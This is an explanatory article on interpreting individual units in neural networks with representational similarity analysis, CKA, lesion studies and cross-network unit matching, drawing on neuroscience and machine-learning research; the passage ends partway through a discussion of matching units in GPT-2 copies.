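# Interpreting individual units in neural networks with similarity analysis and lesions

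## What units, similarity measures and lesions are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through many simple computing elements called units. Training sets the strength of the connections between units, and nobody decides in advance what any one unit will do. To find out what units do after training, researchers have borrowed two methods from neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a brain and a network, by how far apart the same inputs are in each system's representations. A lesion study disables part of a system and measures how the system's behaviour changes. Together, the methods can help match a unit in one network with a similar unit in another, and then test whether each network depends on its unit.

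### Units, layers and activations

A small image classifier, for example, might receive colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) and sort them into ten classes, including dog, cat and airplane. It has 16 units in the first layer, 32 in the second, 64 in the third, and then ten output units, one per class. Each layer takes its input from the layer before. The network's answer is the class whose output unit has the highest number.

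Every unit does the same kind of arithmetic. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function, which is roughly what a biological neuron does, as Lindsay notes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). In symbols:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights and b. The result, a, is the unit's activation for that photograph.

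The first two layers of the example are convolutional. Each unit in these layers slides a small filter across the photograph and outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position. This grid is called a feature map, or channel. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit, and take the average or maximum over the grid when they want a single activation.

In image classifiers, units usually respond to edges in the early layers, more complex textures in later layers, and object categories in the final layer (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*).

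### Tuning and directions

Neuroscientists describe a single neuron by its tuning. A tuning curve describes how a neuron's firing depends on some variable, such as the angle of an edge (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). In the classic example, Hubel and Wiesel found that many neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire according to the position and orientation of an edge. Such a neuron fires most at its preferred orientation, and its firing falls off on either side in a bell-shaped curve.

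Because photographs vary in many ways, the tuning of a unit in the classifier means the pattern of its activations over a set of inputs. For a set of 1,000 photographs, the unit's tuning is the list of its 1,000 outputs, one for each photograph. Its tuning may be quite different on another set.

One unit's activation is rarely enough to identify the input. A neuron that prefers upright edges fires equally for edges tilted 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right, and telling them apart requires a second neuron with a different preference. This is one reason to look at many units together. If a layer has n units, its activations for one photograph form a point in a space with n axes, one per unit. Photographs that produce similar activations have points that lie close together, and the distances between all the points make up the layer's geometry.

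Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that tuning determines geometry while geometry does not determine tuning. Shift or rotate the whole cloud of points, and every distance stays the same while the individual units change what they do. Here is an invented case with two units per network and three photographs:

| Photograph | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
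| Dog | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Cat | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Airplane | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In both networks, the dog and the cat are each 5 away from the airplane and about 7.07 from each other, so the geometries are identical. But network A has one unit that responds only to the dog and another that responds only to the cat, while network B has neither.

Network B still carries the dog signal in a combination of its units. Multiplying its first unit by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the two, gives 7.4 for the dog, 2.4 for the cat and 2.4 for the airplane. The dog's total is 5 higher than the others, the same gap as in unit 1 of network A. A weighted combination like this is called a direction. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight, so most questions about a unit also make sense for a direction, and single units may not always be the right thing to study.

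### Where the two methods come from

Similarity analysis began as a way to avoid a matching problem. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another. To check a model of vision directly against a recording, a researcher has to say which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. A channel might be a single cell or a voxel, a small block of tissue in a functional MRI scan that contains many neurons. The same problem arises when comparing two recording techniques, two people or two species.

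Their solution was to compare dissimilarity matrices instead of the activity patterns themselves. A system's dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between its activation patterns for every pair of inputs. They demonstrated the method by relating MRI responses to objects, in early visual cortex and in a region known for its response to faces, to computational models of widely varying complexity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, add that comparing these tables avoids the need to map units directly between systems, which generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

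The method works by discarding information about which unit is which, as the two invented networks illustrate, so anyone interested in individual units needs a further step to recover it.

Lesion inference is much older. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who in the 19th century linked specific impairments to damage in specific parts of the brain. A famous later case is the patient H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and her colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *Lesion studies in contemporary neuroscience* (Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues, 2019) also describes animal studies, in which experimenters induce the lesion themselves instead of waiting for an injury.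 Newer techniques briefly silence brain tissue, with magnetic pulses in people or with light in animals.

Genon and colleagues explain that brain lesions in patients are hard to use as experiments because the patient may have had small strokes or cognitive problems before the lesion, natural damage is not randomly distributed across the brain, and the brain adapts after the injury.

To lesion a unit in the image classifier, the researcher fixes its activation, for instance at zero, so that it no longer depends on the photograph, and then runs the test photographs through again. This takes a line or two of code, and many papers call it ablation. The lesion effect is the resulting change in accuracy, or in another measure the researcher has stated.

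### What a correlation shows and what an intervention shows

A similarity score is a correlation between two sets of activation patterns over some inputs. A lesion is an intervention in which the researcher changes one thing and observes what follows.

Suppose a unit in the classifier's third layer is highly active for photographs with grass, and most of the dogs stand on grass. The unit helps to separate dogs from airplanes, so it contributes to the layer's geometry. If all its outgoing weights are set to zero, the third layer's activations don't change, because those weights come after them, and any similarity score for that layer stays the same. But the unit can no longer influence the answer, so lesioning it has no effect. A layer's similarity score therefore can't establish by itself that the network uses what the score picks up.

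He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who survey neuroscience methods for use on artificial networks, also write that geometry is useful for generating hypotheses about how a system works but does not directly support causal claims. They are equally cautious about identifying regions by their activity. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, for example, become active when people deceive, but neuroscientists still debate whether deception depends on them. Lesions can answer such questions because, according to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023), they identify regions that a function needs, not merely regions involved in it.

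A single lesion that causes a single deficit is weak evidence that a unit has a specialised role. If silencing a unit impairs recognition of dogs but not airplanes, dogs may simply be the harder class, and so the first to suffer from any damage. The traditional remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which lesioning a second unit impairs recognition of airplanes but not dogs. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because the two classes cannot each be harder than the other.

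### Necessary and sufficient

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if a lesion to it harms that behaviour. Lesion effects come in degrees, so a claim of necessity should report the size of the effect, even though necessity in strict logic is all or nothing. A unit is sufficient for a behaviour if setting its activation produces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs as usual. To test this, a researcher can give the classifier an image of an airplane, set one unit to the activation it had for a dog, and check whether the answer changes to "dog". He and colleagues point out that a successful swap does not show necessity, because other means might also produce the behaviour.

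A unit can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse, even in a very small circuit. Suppose two units both detect dogs, and the output unit for "dog" becomes active if either of them does. Each detector is then sufficient to activate the output unit, but neither is necessary, because the other can activate it alone. If the output unit instead needs both detectors to be active, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

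Real brains seem to contain many examples of the first arrangement. According to Genon and colleagues, researchers once hoped to determine which regions a task requires by using lesions to find the necessary regions and brain imaging to find the sufficient ones. They gave up this hope when it became clear that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour.

The word "sufficient" can mislead because clinicians often apply it to the damage rather than to the structure. In an example from *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, if a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, then lesioning X is sufficient to impair Y, although damage elsewhere might impair it too. This amounts to saying that X itself is necessary for Y.

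Whether a unit counts as important depends on which behaviour is measured, which inputs are used and whether the weights stay frozen after the lesion. Suppose a lesion drops a classifier's accuracy on dogs from 90% to 40% and affects no other class. Average accuracy over ten equally common classes falls by only 5 points, so a researcher who reports only the average could reasonably call the unit unimportant. Similarly, a unit that the network needs for photographs may do nothing for line drawings. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a small network that plays an arcade game and kept its weights fixed throughout. If they had trained the damaged network further, other units might have taken over the lost function.

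Researchers disagree about this last condition when it is applied to brains. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* revisits the neurobiologist Grobstein's argument that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but never prove it necessary. Damage in one place can disturb a distant circuit that would otherwise have produced the behaviour, so a deficit does not prove that the damaged part was necessary. The paper accepts this argument where deficits change over time, another circuit can do the same work, or the context matters. It argues that researchers can still infer necessity in some cases, such as when the link between damage and deficit is stable over time and the same in every individual.

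A frozen network does not change over time, so time is no longer a problem. Context still matters, but here it is the choice of inputs. Training runs differ from one another as individuals do, which is a good reason to lesion more than one trained copy before making a general claim.

### Three separate questions

A researcher can ask what a unit responds to, whether the network depends on it, and whether a person can name what it does. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, finding that a unit is active for dogs doesn't establish that the network uses it to detect dogs, or that "dog detector" is an accurate name for it.

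Recording a unit's activations shows how it responds, but only to the inputs in the recording. It doesn't show whether the network depends on the unit, as the grass unit illustrates. Lindsay argues that researchers cannot always trust their intuitions about complex nonlinear systems, and gives as an example the assumption that a cell that responds strongly to a stimulus must be important for processing it.

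Dependence on a unit does not establish the unit's job either. Fakhar and Hilgetag recount an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for particular games, but that does not make them specific to those games, because transistors carry out simple operations that many programs share. Jonas and Kording called the picture their lesions produced "grossly misleading".

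Names are the least reliable of the three, because they depend on the vocabulary of the person looking. Some units have obvious names. Examples from He and colleagues include a unit in an artificial network that detects airplanes, and a neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They add that most components are much harder to understand, probably because components and nameable features don't correspond one to one. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. For units in the intermediate layers of an image classifier, a meaningful description of the preferred input is not always available, as Barrett and colleagues note, but the network may still depend on such units.

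### Why artificial networks suit these methods

Both methods work better on artificial networks than on the brains for which neuroscientists developed them. A similarity analysis of a brain uses a noisy sample of its neurons, or voxels that each combine signals from many neurons. A researcher can record all 112 units below the classifier's output layer, for every photograph, without noise. Lindsay notes that experimenters have far less access to even the simplest organisms, including the worm *C. elegans*. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers can know every weight, every input the network has received and the learning process that produced the weights.

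Lesion studies benefit even more from using artificial networks. Silencing exactly one neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, but in a network a researcher can silence any unit, restore it, and move on to the next. Networks also avoid most of the problems of studying patients with brain damage. The researcher can measure how the intact network performs, choose where to lesion it, and keep the weights frozen so that it can't recover.

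Barrett and colleagues concede that researchers do not fully understand the solutions these networks learn, even with every number available. Lindsay sees some value in this position, because researchers who study artificial networks cannot attribute a puzzling result to input from an unrecorded region, as neuroscientists always can.

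## Comparing layers with representational similarity analysis

To compare two layers with RSA, a researcher runs the same inputs through both, computes a dissimilarity matrix for each layer, and measures how well the two matrices agree. The layers can come from one network, two training runs or different networks, and they need not have the same number of units. The result is one number for the pair of layers, so learning about a single unit takes further work.

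### From photographs to a score

A researcher might compare the third layer of the small classifier, which has 64 units, across two copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. The researcher first chooses the inputs, say 1,000 test photographs with 100 from each class, and records the layer's activations in both networks. The first network's activations form a table X with 1,000 rows, one per photograph, and 64 columns, one per unit, where xᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for photograph i. The second network's activations form a table Y of the same size.

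Next comes the distance between every pair of rows in X. The simplest choice is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences over all units:

d²(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

With 1,000 photographs there are 499,500 pairs, and the layer's dissimilarity matrix contains the distance for each pair. The matrix shows which distinctions the layer makes strongly. Kriegeskorte and Wei use the example of neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of angles, two edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different neurons, so the distance between them is as large as for two edges at right angles. If each neuron responds to a wide range, the same two edges activate overlapping sets of neurons, and the distance is much smaller.

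The researcher then computes the same matrix for Y and correlates the two sets of 499,500 distances. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, unless researchers have good reason to expect a linear relationship. The type of rank correlation matters when one matrix contains many ties, such as a matrix with 0 for two photographs of the same class and 1 for any other pair. In a simulation where they knew the true model, Spearman's coefficient ranked two such category models above it, while Kendall's τ_A, which handles ties differently, ranked it first.

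The last step is to check whether the correlation could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the photograph labels of one matrix, so that its rows and columns move together, and recomputes the correlation. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the fraction that gave a correlation at least as high as the real one. The researcher shouldn't shuffle the individual distances instead, because all the distances that involve one photograph depend on each other. In a course notebook, Chang warns that shuffling distances can give p-values that are too low, although he also considers the label shuffle too conservative for small samples. The test can't be used with very small sets of inputs, because they have too few possible orders. Six inputs have only 720, so Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven, and their toolbox requires 20.

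A significance test is easy to pass. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the simulated brain region, even though several of the correlations were very small. They recommend comparing candidates with one another. The label shuffle can't do this because its null hypothesis is that two matrices are unrelated, not that two candidates fit equally well. When there are too few subjects to test across, they resample the inputs with replacement (a bootstrap) and check how much the difference in fit between candidates varies.

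### Why the score cannot single out a unit

Networks A and B, described earlier, had identical distances but different units. Rotating a layer has the same effect. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 0) for input A, (0, 1) for input B and (1, 1) for input C. Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, so that the new unit 1 is 0.71 times the difference between the old units, and the new unit 2 is 0.71 times their sum:

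| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The squared distances in the original layer are 2 for AB and 1 for both AC and BC. In the rotated layer, A and B differ by 1.41 on unit 1 and not at all on unit 2, so their squared distance is still 2. The other two squared distances are still 1. The two distance matrices are therefore identical, and RSA gives the layers a perfect score.

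But the tuning of unit 1 has gone from (1, 0, 1) to (0.71, −0.71, 0). It used to respond equally to A and C, and now it has a different activation for each input.

According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection of the layer, provided the noise is equal in all directions, while a single linear decoder reveals just one projection. A unit is also one projection, but the matrix does not identify which projections are units.

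Whether rotating a layer changes the matrix depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distances stay the same when the layer is rotated or shifted. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation patterns, stays the same under rotation but can change under a shift.

Correlation distance, a popular choice in neuroscience, generally changes under both. It is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two activation patterns across units. Computing r involves subtracting each pattern's mean over the units, and that mean depends on which directions are units. Suppose we add a third unit to the example that outputs 0 for every input, and rotate only the first two. The correlation distances change from 1.5 for AB, 0.5 for AC and 0.5 for BC to 1, 0.5 and 0.13. A and B were equally far from C before the rotation, but B is much closer afterward. Some rotations,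 such as swapping two units, leave the distances unchanged. This sensitivity doesn't help to find a particular unit, since a lower score doesn't show which unit caused it.

### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks usually use a close relative of RSA called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. After subtracting each unit's average over the photographs, the linear version is

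CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table M. Each entry of YᵀX takes one unit from each network and measures how far their activations rise and fall together over the photographs. With 64 units in each layer, the numerator adds up 4,096 of these values after squaring them. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show that this comparison of units is also a comparison of inputs. A researcher can get the same numerator by making a table for each network of the similarity between every pair of photographs, multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and adding up the products. Rotating a layer changes the individual terms for pairs of units but not their total, so CKA between the example layer and its rotated copy is 1. To match units, a researcher has to use the individual terms.

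The general formula allows other measures of similarity. If K and L are the tables of similarities between n inputs, and H is the operation that subtracts row or column means, then

HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, was originally a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Linear CKA uses dot products as similarities. A common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−d²/2σ²), which emphasises near neighbours when σ is small.

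Linear CKA is linked to RSA through squared Euclidean distances. If D is the matrix of these distances and K is the dot-product table, then −½HDH equals HKH. Centring two squared-distance matrices in this way and taking the cosine similarity between the results therefore gives linear CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores more than rotation. It finds weighted combinations of units in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible, and its score stays the same under any invertible linear change to a layer, including stretching some directions and shrinking others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any index with this property gives no useful comparison when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 photographs, any two layers that each have 1,000 linearly independent units would get the same score against a third layer, whatever they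 had learned.

They also argue that a similarity index should account for how much activations vary along each direction. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. An index that ignores the amount of variation gives the same score to two networks that share only these large components as to two that share only the tiny ones. In their experiments, CKA identified the corresponding layers of networks trained from different starts where earlier indexes failed.

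### How much each unit contributes

Squared Euclidean distance offers a way back to individual units. Because it is a sum over units, the layer's matrix is the sum of one matrix per unit, each containing only the squared differences in that unit's activation. In the example:

| Pair | Whole layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
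| AC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each unit of the original layer contributes half of the total squared distance. After the rotation, unit 1 contributes 75% and unit 2 contributes 25%. A unit's share of this total equals its share of the layer's variance, so a large share may only mean that the unit's activations vary a lot. The share for a chosen subset of pairs is more informative. For example, if one unit accounts for most of the distance between dog and cat photographs, it is a good candidate for further study.

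A single-unit matrix can also be compared with a matrix for a candidate feature. Suppose inputs A and C contain grass and B does not. The feature matrix then has a 1 for AB and BC, the pairs that differ in whether they contain grass, and a 0 for AC. Its Pearson correlation with unit 1's matrix is 1 before the rotation and 0.5 after it, while its correlation with the whole layer's matrix is 0.5 both times. The single-unit matrices can therefore distinguish a layer with a dedicated grass unit from a layer with none, but the whole layer's matrix can't.

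Three pairs are far too few for a real test. With 1,000 photographs, the researcher can repeat the earlier label-shuffling test for each of the 64 units. About three units would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the researcher needs to correct the threshold for the number of tests.

Squaring also discards the sign, so a unit that switches off for grass has the same matrix as one that switches on. When the feature has a known value for every photograph, correlating those values directly with the unit's activations is simpler and keeps the sign. The matrix is more useful when the candidate exists only as a set of similarities, such as people's judgements of how alike two photographs are.

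This decomposition doesn't work for every distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't split into a sum over units because it takes a square root. Cosine and correlation distance divide by the length of the whole pattern, so each unit's contribution depends on the activity of all the other units.

### Choices that change the answer

The choice of inputs limits what any matrix can show. If every dog in the set stands on grass and no other animal does, a dog feature and a grass feature have the same matrix, and no analysis of those photographs can separate them. The researcher needs to add photographs of dogs indoors and of empty lawns. In convolutional layers, the researcher also has to choose whether to average each feature map or keep every position in it. Averaging makes two photographs of the same dog in different corners look similar, while keeping the positions can make them look very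 different.

The choice of distance measure matters most for inputs that barely activate the layer. Two of these weak activation patterns are close in Euclidean distance because all their values are near zero. Correlation distance rescales each pattern first, so the same two patterns can be as far apart as any pair in the set. A researcher using correlation distance to measure how different activations are should first check whether weak patterns are producing large distances.

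Noise in brain recordings makes the measured squared distances too large on average, because random errors push patterns apart more often than together. If the noise differs between inputs, it can also change the order of the distances. One remedy is to make two independent recordings and multiply the difference between two patterns in one by the same difference in the other, so that the errors cancel on average. Another tool is the noise ceiling, which Nili and colleagues define as the correlation that the true model would reach given the noise in the data. They estimate its lower bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's.

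Comparisons between artificial networks don't need these corrections, as long as the networks run without random components. A researcher with ten trained copies of a network could still use the lower-bound calculation, with copies in place of people, to find out how much agreement to expect between networks that differ only in their random initialization.

A few highly variable units can dominate the similarity score. Suppose two layers have 100 units each and share one unit, whose activations have a standard deviation of 10. The other 99 units in each layer have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another and with everything in the other layer. Linear CKA between the two layers is then 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, although the layers share only 1% of their units. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA lowers the score to 0.01.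 RSA with squared Euclidean distances has the same weakness.

Kornblith and colleagues consider the emphasis on large components a reason to use CKA, because those components are consistent across networks. This is reasonable for identifying corresponding layers but poorly suited to studying individual units, where a unit with small activations may matter just as much because later weights can amplify them. But if the units are rescaled, the score is no longer invariant to rotation, and units that barely vary get as much weight as all the others. Reporting the score with and without rescaling at least shows whether the agreement depends on a few units.

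### How far to trust a CKA value

CKA can also be high simply because there are too few inputs. For two unrelated layers, each with p independent and equally variable random units, linear CKA on n inputs is close to p/(p + n). With 1,000 units and 100 photographs that is 0.91, and with 10,000 photographs it is 0.09. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables, where each photograph is compared with itself and the value is large in any layer. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets these diagonals to zero, and calculates it over small batches so the activations for the whole dataset don't have to fit in memory.

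The number of inputs needed depends on the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared sets with 1 to 40 images from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most versions, including the linear one, became stable at 10,000 images. The RBF version with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000 because it relies on fine detail among near neighbours. Brain studies often use far fewer images. Nili and colleagues, for example, simulated an experiment with 92.

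The type of layer also affects the CKA score. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) cites earlier work that found CKA overly sensitive to differences in architecture, so it can underestimate the similarity between, for example, convolutional and deconvolutional layers. A CKA of 0.6 between layers of different types is therefore hard to compare with 0.6 between layers of the same type. For pairs of different types, the paper discusses only how the score varies.

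*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a CKA near 1 between successive layers of a network establishes only that their geometry is similar, not that the later layer is an identity mapping of the earlier one. The rotated example had a perfect score, even though neither unit was a copy. Lesions can test whether two such layers also function alike.

### Which measures separate known groups

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well seven similarity measures recover known differences between models. They used 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet and grouped into families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. A good measure, by their standard, gives high similarity within a family and low similarity between families. They scored this with d′, the difference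 between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the two sets of similarities.

| Measure | How it compares two layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (correlation distance) | Correlates the dissimilarity matrices | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares the tables of similarities between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs units with units, allowing fractional pairs | 3.59 |
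| Procrustes alignment | Rotates one layer to fit the other | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts one layer from any weighted combination of the other's units | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Correlates combinations of units, weighted by their contribution to the layer | 1.55 |
| Singular vector CCA | Correlates combinations of units after dropping low-variance directions | 1.02 |

These figures are for the last layer before the output, on ImageNet photographs, and three other image sets gave a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues found similar results in the fMRI responses of four people to 1,000 natural images. They tested whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to the same visual region in two people than to different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than linear predictivity. The two CCA methods were no longer among them because the large number of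 voxels inflated their scores.

Testing whether a measure separates model families is sensible, but it assumes that the families differ in what the measure captures. If convolutional networks and transformers contain much the same linearly readable information, a measure of that information should give them similar scores, and a low d′ would not be a flaw in the measure. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects shared solutions or limitations of the methods.

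Wu and colleagues also describe RSA as unaffected by rotation, which is not generally true with the correlation distance they used. This probably made little difference to the ranking, because linear CKA is unaffected by rotation and scored almost the same as RSA. When they repeated the comparison at different network depths, the pattern of which models resembled which was less stable for CKA than for soft matching.

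Combining the measures with similarity network fusion gave a d′ of 12.42 for the models, about three times the best single score. This method builds a graph of similar models for each measure and then strengthens the links the graphs share. Averaging the scores did not produce this gain. However, strengthening links between neighbours tends to tighten clusters, so some of the gain may come from the procedure itself. The fused graph grouped self-supervised models (those trained without labels) together regardless of architecture. On a different image set, CIFAR-10, the self-supervised models fell into different clusters, while the supervised models' clusters stayed the same.

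The comparison between soft matching and Procrustes alignment is the most interesting for studying individual units. Both methods fit one layer to the other, but soft matching keeps the units as they are, while Procrustes alignment can rotate them into new combinations. Soft matching, the stricter method, separated the families better. If every network divided its layers into units arbitrarily, pairing units should reveal little similarity even within a family. The result suggests that related networks share some of their individual units' tuning as well as their geometry.

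## Matching individual units between networks

Matching units starts from the same pairwise comparisons that linear CKA adds up. A researcher runs 1,000 photographs through two trained copies of the small classifier and correlates every unit in one network's third layer with every unit in the other's. For unit k in the first network and unit m in the second, the correlation is

rₖₘ = Σᵢ (xᵢₖ − x̄ₖ)(yᵢₘ − ȳₘ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢₖ − x̄ₖ)² × Σᵢ (yᵢₘ − ȳₘ)²)

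where i runs over the photographs and a bar marks a unit's average activation. With 64 units in each layer, there are 4,096 correlations. A value of 1 means that two units rise and fall exactly together. Scale doesn't matter, so a unit can be a perfect match for another whose activations are ten times larger. In convolutional layers, researchers often count each position in the feature map as a separate observation. Two units then have to respond at the same places in a photograph, as well as to the same photographs.

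### Three ways to pair units

The correlations alone don't determine which units belong together. Suppose network 1 has units a and b, network 2 has units u and v, and their correlations are:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.3 |

The simplest rule is best match, which matches each unit in network 1 to its most highly correlated unit in network 2. Here, it matches both a and b in network 1 to u in network 2, leaving v unmatched. The result depends on which network the researcher starts from. If the researcher starts from network 2, the rule matches both u and v to a.

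One-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once and chooses the pairs with the highest total correlation. Pairing a with v and b with u gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, while pairing a with u and b with v gives 1.2. The rule therefore doesn't pair a with u, even though they have the highest correlation, because u is the only unit that correlates well with b. Two layers of 64 units each have about 10⁸⁹ possible assignments, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

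The strictest rule, mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Here it keeps only a–u. Unit b's best match is u, with a correlation of 0.85, but b has no partner because u's best match is a.

| Rule | Pairs | Units left over |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, from network 1 | a–u, b–u | v |
| One-to-one assignment | a–v, b–u | none |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | a–u | b, v |

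The choice of matching rule depends on the question. If units a and b serve the same function in network 1, and u alone serves it in network 2, best match will show this by pairing both a and b with u. One-to-one assignment will hide it, because u can be paired with only one of them. For lesioning a unit and its counterpart, a mutual pair is a better choice because neither unit has a better match in the other network.

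### When a high correlation is only luck

The highest of many correlations can be large even if no two units are related. Over 100 independent photographs, correlations between unrelated units average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The highest of 64 such correlations is typically about 0.24, and the highest of 100,000 is about 0.42. Using 10,000 photographs solves this problem by lowering the highest of 100,000 to about 0.04.

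When two layers have similar geometry, they carry much the same information, so almost any direction in one will correlate with something in the other. Using more inputs doesn't change this. In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 45 degrees, the original unit 1 still has a correlation of 0.87 with the rotated unit 1, even though the rotated unit is an equal mixture of both original units.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, handle both problems by matching each unit a second time, against a randomly rotated copy of the other network's layers. (They multiply the activations by a random matrix, which is only approximately a rotation.) The copy has just as many units and carries the same information, but each of its units is an arbitrary mixture of the real ones. A unit's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real unit minus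 its best correlation with a rotated one, averaged over the other networks:

excess = (1/M) Σ (best r with a real unit − best r with a rotated unit)

where the sum runs over the M other networks. Suppose a unit's best real matches average 0.80 and its best rotated matches average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.55, which is good evidence of a counterpart. If the rotated matches averaged 0.60 instead, the excess would be only 0.20. Such a unit probably tracks something that many directions track, such as the overall brightness of the photograph.

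### Matched units in image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had nearly the same design as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then matched units in the same layer of two networks by correlating their activations over the ImageNet validation photographs and over positions in the feature maps.

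| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Even in the first layer, the best matches ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Networks with the same design, data and accuracy can therefore differ in most of their later units. Li and colleagues did not subtract a rotated baseline, so some of the matches above 0.5 may reflect shared geometry rather than shared units.

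Best match and one-to-one assignment chose the same partner for most units, especially those with strong matches. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one assignment has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

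Some units recur even across networks with very different designs and training. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared five networks that analyse images with three that generate them. They produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through the analysing networks, and stretched the feature maps to a common size so they could correlate units from any layer. They paired two units if each was among the other's five best matches, a looser form of mutual nearest neighbours. Then they kept the generator's units that had a partner in every analysing network, and grouped units that responded to the same thing.

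About 50 groups typically remained. For images of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the groups included units for the fish and for the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as for contours and shading. The networks have thousands of channels, so 50 groups don't suggest that most units are shared. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be among each other's best matches while being only weakly correlated.

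### Matched units in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared units in five copies of GPT-2 medium, a version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The copies had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues recorded each copy's 98,304 feed-forward units, which work much like the classifier's units, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared every unit in one copy with every unit in each of the other four, regardless of layer, which required almost 10 billion correlations for each pair of copies.

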